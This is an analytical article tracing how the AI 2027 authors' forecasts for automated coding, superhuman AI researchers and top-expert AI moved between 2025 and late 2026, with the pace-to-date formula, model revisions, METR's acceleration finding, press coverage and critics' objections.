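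The pace of AI 2027 gave similar dates for automated coding to the team's three other forecasting methods, which extend the trends in time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo found this agreement striking, but it is weaker confirmation than four separate sources of evidence would be, because the methods overlap. Uplift and revenue are also among the things he graded, and so, at least in February, were time horizons. If one of these trends is misleading, it will skew both the pace and the forecast that extends that trend in the same direction.

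### From a pace to a date

The authors convert a pace to a date with a short formula:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

AI 2027 was published at the start of April 2025, or 2025.25, and the formula places the automation of coding 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At a pace of 0.75, the same progress takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, which moves the automation of coding to around the beginning of August 2027.

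The scenario's superhuman coder actually arrives in March 2027. The formula is for the Automated Coder, the authors' somewhat weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. An earlier date for a weaker milestone is reasonable, but the choice matters. The table gives both versions, along with the date of superintelligence if the scenario reaches it at the very end of 2027:

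| Pace | Coding automated (authors' formula) | Counting to March 2027 instead | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | March 2028 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The difference between the two columns may explain an inconsistency in the team's posts. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 at a pace of 65%, but the August formula gives December 2027. Counting to March 2027 gives 2028, and so does allowing for slower growth in computing power, as the team had done in February.

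Because the formula divides by the pace, an error in the pace shifts the date more when the pace is low. One percentage point moves the date by about two and a half weeks at a pace of 60% and by about eight days at 90%. The disputed ways of averaging the February scores give paces from 58% to 84%. At 58% the date is April 2028, and at 84% it is May 2027, about eleven months earlier.

The formula gives absurd results for a metric whose starting value was wrong. Uplift's score of 17% would put automated coding in the middle of 2035. But if uplift is following the expected curve about nine months late, as the authors' revised estimates suggest, the forecast should move back by nine months, to October 2027. The authors accept that pace is an unnatural way to describe uplift, but they still include the score in an average that they convert to a date by division.

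### Why the pace may not stay constant

The formula assumes that the world will keep moving through the scenario at the same speed. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years, so they moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

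They made the adjustment with the AI Futures Model, a computer model of AI progress that the team had released in December 2025. They first switched off the expected slowdown and set the model so that takeoff happened on the dates implied by the 65% pace. When they switched the slowdown back on, the start of takeoff moved by roughly half a year and the end by about a year.

The model tracks *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. The authors warned that slower growth in effective compute might not feel like slower progress. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, which would shorten takeoff. The adjusted range is a better estimate than the simple formula gives, but it depends on a model whose most important assumptions are about events that haven't happened yet.

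AI's contribution to its own development is an even bigger reason for doubt. If AI sped up algorithmic progress by a constant factor of 1.3, while the scenario's factor rose from 1.5 in early 2026 to 1.9 at the end of the year and 3 in January 2027, algorithmic progress would run at 87%, 68% and 43% of the scenario's speed at those three times. The measured pace would fall sharply because the scenario had accelerated, even though real progress had not slowed.

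The calculated pace can also rise just because time passes, even if the delay stays the same. A world that follows the scenario exactly nine months late has made none of the progress predicted by then after nine months, 45% after 16.5 months and 70% after 30 months.

Results from 2025 can't show which of these possibilities is correct. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

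## How the authors' timelines moved

Nine months after making that guess, the authors wrote that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 after all. Their timelines had grown longer during 2025, mostly because they fixed their forecasting model, and then shorter again during 2026, mostly because AI progressed faster than they had expected.

### The forecasts by milestone

The changes are hard to follow because the authors have forecast four different milestones. The superhuman coder and the somewhat weaker Automated Coder concern only coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also choose which experiments to run and learn from the results. A company with SARs would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors use "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

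Kokotajlo and Lifland have the longest public record:

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
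| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | July 2025 | | 2033 |
| TED-AI | August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| TED-AI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A year without a month means the middle of that year, as in the AI Futures Project's plots. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI follow from the project's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

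Comparing forecast dates for different milestones is misleading. Lifland forecast 2030 for the superhuman coder and later forecast mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone. He had therefore become slightly more pessimistic about the speed of progress, even though the two dates are about the same.

### Why the forecasts grew longer in 2025

Kokotajlo had expected AGI in 2027 ever since he joined OpenAI in late 2022. He moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, shortly before the scenario came out, because Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him that AI would still face several obstacles after mastering the existing benchmarks. He suspected that the argument convinced him partly because the gains from training ever larger models had slowed.

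In August 2025 he talked to Ryan Greenblatt, who had just lengthened his own timelines after the release of GPT-5, and moved his estimate to the end of 2029. By November he was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Both changes were mainly responses to AI progress that year.

Lifland's changes had more to do with the model. In July he added two years to his timeline because the April model had needed corrections and METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In November he added another two after seeing early results from the April model's replacement. On 22 November the authors added the clarifying note about their medians to *AI 2027*.

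### The model of December 2025

The new model came out on 31 December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon the forecaster thinks is needed to fully automate coding. It slows the trend if computing power and staff grow more slowly, and accelerates it as AI speeds up research or longer tasks become easier to master.

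The second stage ends with the SAR. Once AI does all the coding, progress depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments, and learning from the results. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, and long if a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Better research taste speeds up research, but new ideas become harder to find. In the April 2025 model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the next two would take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and all later doublings would finish within 20 months of the start. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so the first three would take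 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months.

A runaway process is still possible in the new model. The doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and growing computing power adds to progress in all of them. But a takeoff as fast as the scenario's went from a central case to one of several plausible ones.

The bigger change concerned when coding would be automated. Using Lifland's median settings, the simpler of the two April 2025 models put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially, or September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. The authors broke down the five-year difference:

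| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Time horizons grew more slowly than predicted | 0.6 years |
| Other changed estimates, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 years |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly in future | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor | 1 year |

Only the first cause is a clear case of AI progress falling short of a prediction. The largest cause combines two corrections to the old model. In the old model, an AI that permanently doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. But faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so growth slows again. The old model also overestimated how much partly capable AIs would speed up research, and the bug in its calculation caused about half of that error.

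Lifland didn't fully trust the new model either. Its estimate for the Automated Coder was late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although his intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. He still expected events to unfold roughly as in AI 2027, but to take a year or two longer, with the leading company less far ahead. He wrote that he would shorten his timelines if time horizons kept growing at their current pace or AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled.

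### The press reports of a retreat

The model's release led to articles about the authors backing down. The Guardian published one by Aisha Down on 6 January 2026, headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

In a correction published on 27 January, the AI Futures Project said that the Guardian and others had compared the most likely date in the old forecast with the date the new model gives when every setting is at its median, and that this mismatch accounted for part of the apparent delay. The articles had also presented the model's default dates as Kokotajlo's view, although the website said that the defaults used Lifland's settings.

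The new model's date for the superhuman coder is about five years later than the scenario's 2027. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved three and a half years later.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had become substantially longer. The authors admitted that the mistake was easy to make because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or new modes. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

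### The change of direction in April 2026

The forecasts started to shorten three months after the new model came out. On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They had switched to METR's updated set of tasks and added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The new data showed the time horizon growing faster, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

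A simple calculation shows roughly how much each change mattered to Kokotajlo's forecast. Suppose the horizon starts at 1 hour and 10 minutes, roughly where it was in early 2026, and doubles at regular intervals. A year of work is about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 68 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 49 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.7 | 43 |

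The faster doubling time removes 19 months, and the lower requirement removes only about six more. The full model gives earlier dates because it lets progress accelerate, but the comparison suggests that measurements of new models accounted for most of the revision.

The lower requirement is harder to defend. Kokotajlo changed it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, but the model's measured time horizon was already part of the faster trend. He may have counted the same evidence twice, though not necessarily, because an agent that is more useful than its time horizon implies is a reason to think a shorter horizon would be enough. Still, nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and Kokotajlo changed his estimate by a factor of three in three months. This was one reason the authors looked for other methods.

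### Three methods in August 2026

In August the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue. The revenue method relates a leading company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The authors extended this trend to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder.

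They gave the uplift method the most weight. It assumes that the gain from AI, or uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the gain was doubling every five months. It therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

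Counting from the middle of August 2026, this gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives quite different dates:

| Estimate changed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

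Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff had reported 4 in April. The forecast depends far more on current uplift, which people dispute, than on the level an Automated Coder needs. This is an advantage over the time-horizon method, whose result depends heavily on a requirement that looks arbitrary.

A reader objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that a company can do without programmers. For example, if an AI does 95% of coding work instantly but can't do the other 5%, programmers finish their work 20 times as fast, which is exactly Kokotajlo's threshold. But a company that fired its programmers would never finish a project.

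The full model tracks the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which partly addresses the objection. The authors assume this share eventually reaches 100%, because they find it unrealistic that some important tasks would always require people. That is a reasonable view of the long run, but it leaves open when AI will be able to do the last few percent. The reader was right that evidence of AI completing whole projects alone should count for more than evidence of faster programmers.

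All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and the authors' forecasts ended up slightly earlier than in April. Some of the agreement may come from how the authors chose their inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his uplift estimates.

Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time, thought the combined result was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for things the model leaves out, such as the possibility that AI's untrustworthiness will hold automation back more than its weakness.

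The August post also changed what the forecasts mean. The authors' documentation had implied that they were predicting what would actually happen, but some of them had been assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. They now all forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This change alone would give earlier dates for any author who had previously allowed for a slowdown. It also makes the forecasts harder to prove wrong, because their defenders can blame a missed date on a deliberate slowdown.

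On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of AI companies automating the whole research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). This matches his August median for the SAR, the milestone that corresponds to automating all of research, so his view hadn't changed. His date for the Automated Coder, a separate milestone, was earlier.

### The large revision of November 2026

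His forecast changed sharply six weeks later. On 5 November METR published an investigation of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, METR had spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the models' combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

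If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives this figure. It covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so it means much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The authors calculated that it put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. At the end of 2025, the same quantity had been one of the scenario's least accurate predictions.

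All the authors of the November post now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They reached these forecasts by several routes:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
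| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method deserves the least trust. In August, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The method keeps only the simulations that match, so it relies on a few unusual ones whose other settings are probably extreme too. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

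The authors looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. METR's finding bears on the largest correction they had made to the model the previous December, which lowered AI's expected effect on research before coding is fully automated and moved the forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later. If METR is right, that effect was already larger than assumed in the corrected model, and the bug in the old model had accidentally pushed its forecast in the right direction.

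METR's estimate is uncertain, however. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no speedup for AI to have caused. The public version also leaves out the evidence behind METR's conclusion that faster growth in training computation can't account for the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt how the AI Futures Project used them. METR had dismissed computing power for training as the main cause, but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model of AI research, doubling that computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24,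 without any further help from AI.

If AI was responsible for half of the extra speed instead of 80%, its contribution would fall from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.45. That would still be a serious acceleration, but a less startling one given the authors' model.

Tadepalli also considered the reported speedup from AI at Anthropic implausible. In informal polls, staff said that AI made them 12 times as fast in October 2026. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. At OpenAI, answers to a more concrete question implied a speedup of only about 1.3 times, although that question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI.

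The objection about TED-AI is stronger. METR measured progress at AI research, and an excellent AI researcher may still lack the data or experience needed to outperform experts in medicine, law or management. METR's findings give someone who expected this obstacle before November no reason to change their mind. The authors' forecast of a SAR in 2027 therefore has more support than their forecast for TED-AI.

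Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

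News coverage shifted again when the authors moved back toward shorter timelines. Ten months after the Guardian's story about a delay, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the website Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

### The co-forecaster who disagreed from the start

The April 2025 timelines supplement already included a much later forecast for the superhuman coder, a combined median of 2033 from three professional forecasters. They worked for FutureSearch, which describes itself as a co-author of the supplement. In October 2025, FutureSearch published a review of the first six months, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, under the heading "The Not-So-Fast Thesis". The review cited Andrej Karpathy, who had just said that the main bottleneck for agents was "actually making it work".

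FutureSearch wrote that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, but the published medians give a smaller ratio. Counting from April 2025, FutureSearch's median of mid-2033 was 99 months away, about 2.5 times as far as Jurkovic's and 1.6 times as far as Lifland's.

Events first seemed to favor FutureSearch. By the end of 2025, Lifland's forecast for the easier Automated Coder milestone was mid-2032, close to FutureSearch's position. He moved away from that position again as evidence came in during 2026. The disagreement is unsettled because no superhuman coder has arrived, but FutureSearch's longer forecast will now be right only if the recent acceleration fades or runs into an obstacle.

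### Honest updating or an unstable forecast

The authors can defend their revisions as what forecasters ought to do. They published their dates, reasons and settings, and changed direction when the evidence changed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed developments that would be reasons to shorten his timelines. Two of them then happened. Time horizons kept growing rapidly, and the leading company's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026. He did shorten his timelines, and the list is good evidence that he wasn't inventing reasons afterward.

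Most of the changes were also smaller than they look. If a forecaster gives each year around the median a 6% chance, adding nine percentage points to the chance of arrival by the old median date moves the median a year and a half earlier. A modest change of opinion can therefore produce a headline about a new date for superintelligence, especially when the original range covers decades.

This defense doesn't work for November. In December 2025, Lifland gave even the Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. Eleven months later, he thought the more advanced SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027. The model had given this result less than a 4% chance. That could have been very bad luck, but more likely the model's range was too narrow to reflect the authors' uncertainty.

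Another reason for caution is that Lifland and Kokotajlo apparently shortened their timelines too slowly in earlier years. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, but Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, also without moving later. Mowshowitz similarly complained that many people reacting to METR's report were correcting for things they should have noticed months earlier.

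Since April 2025, the forecasts have moved both later and earlier. They lengthened in 2025 largely because the forecasters repaired their model, so the change was poor evidence of whether AI itself was slowing down. Anyone who used the January 2026 medians to plan for the 2030s would have had less than a year before the same forecasters called for an urgent pause.
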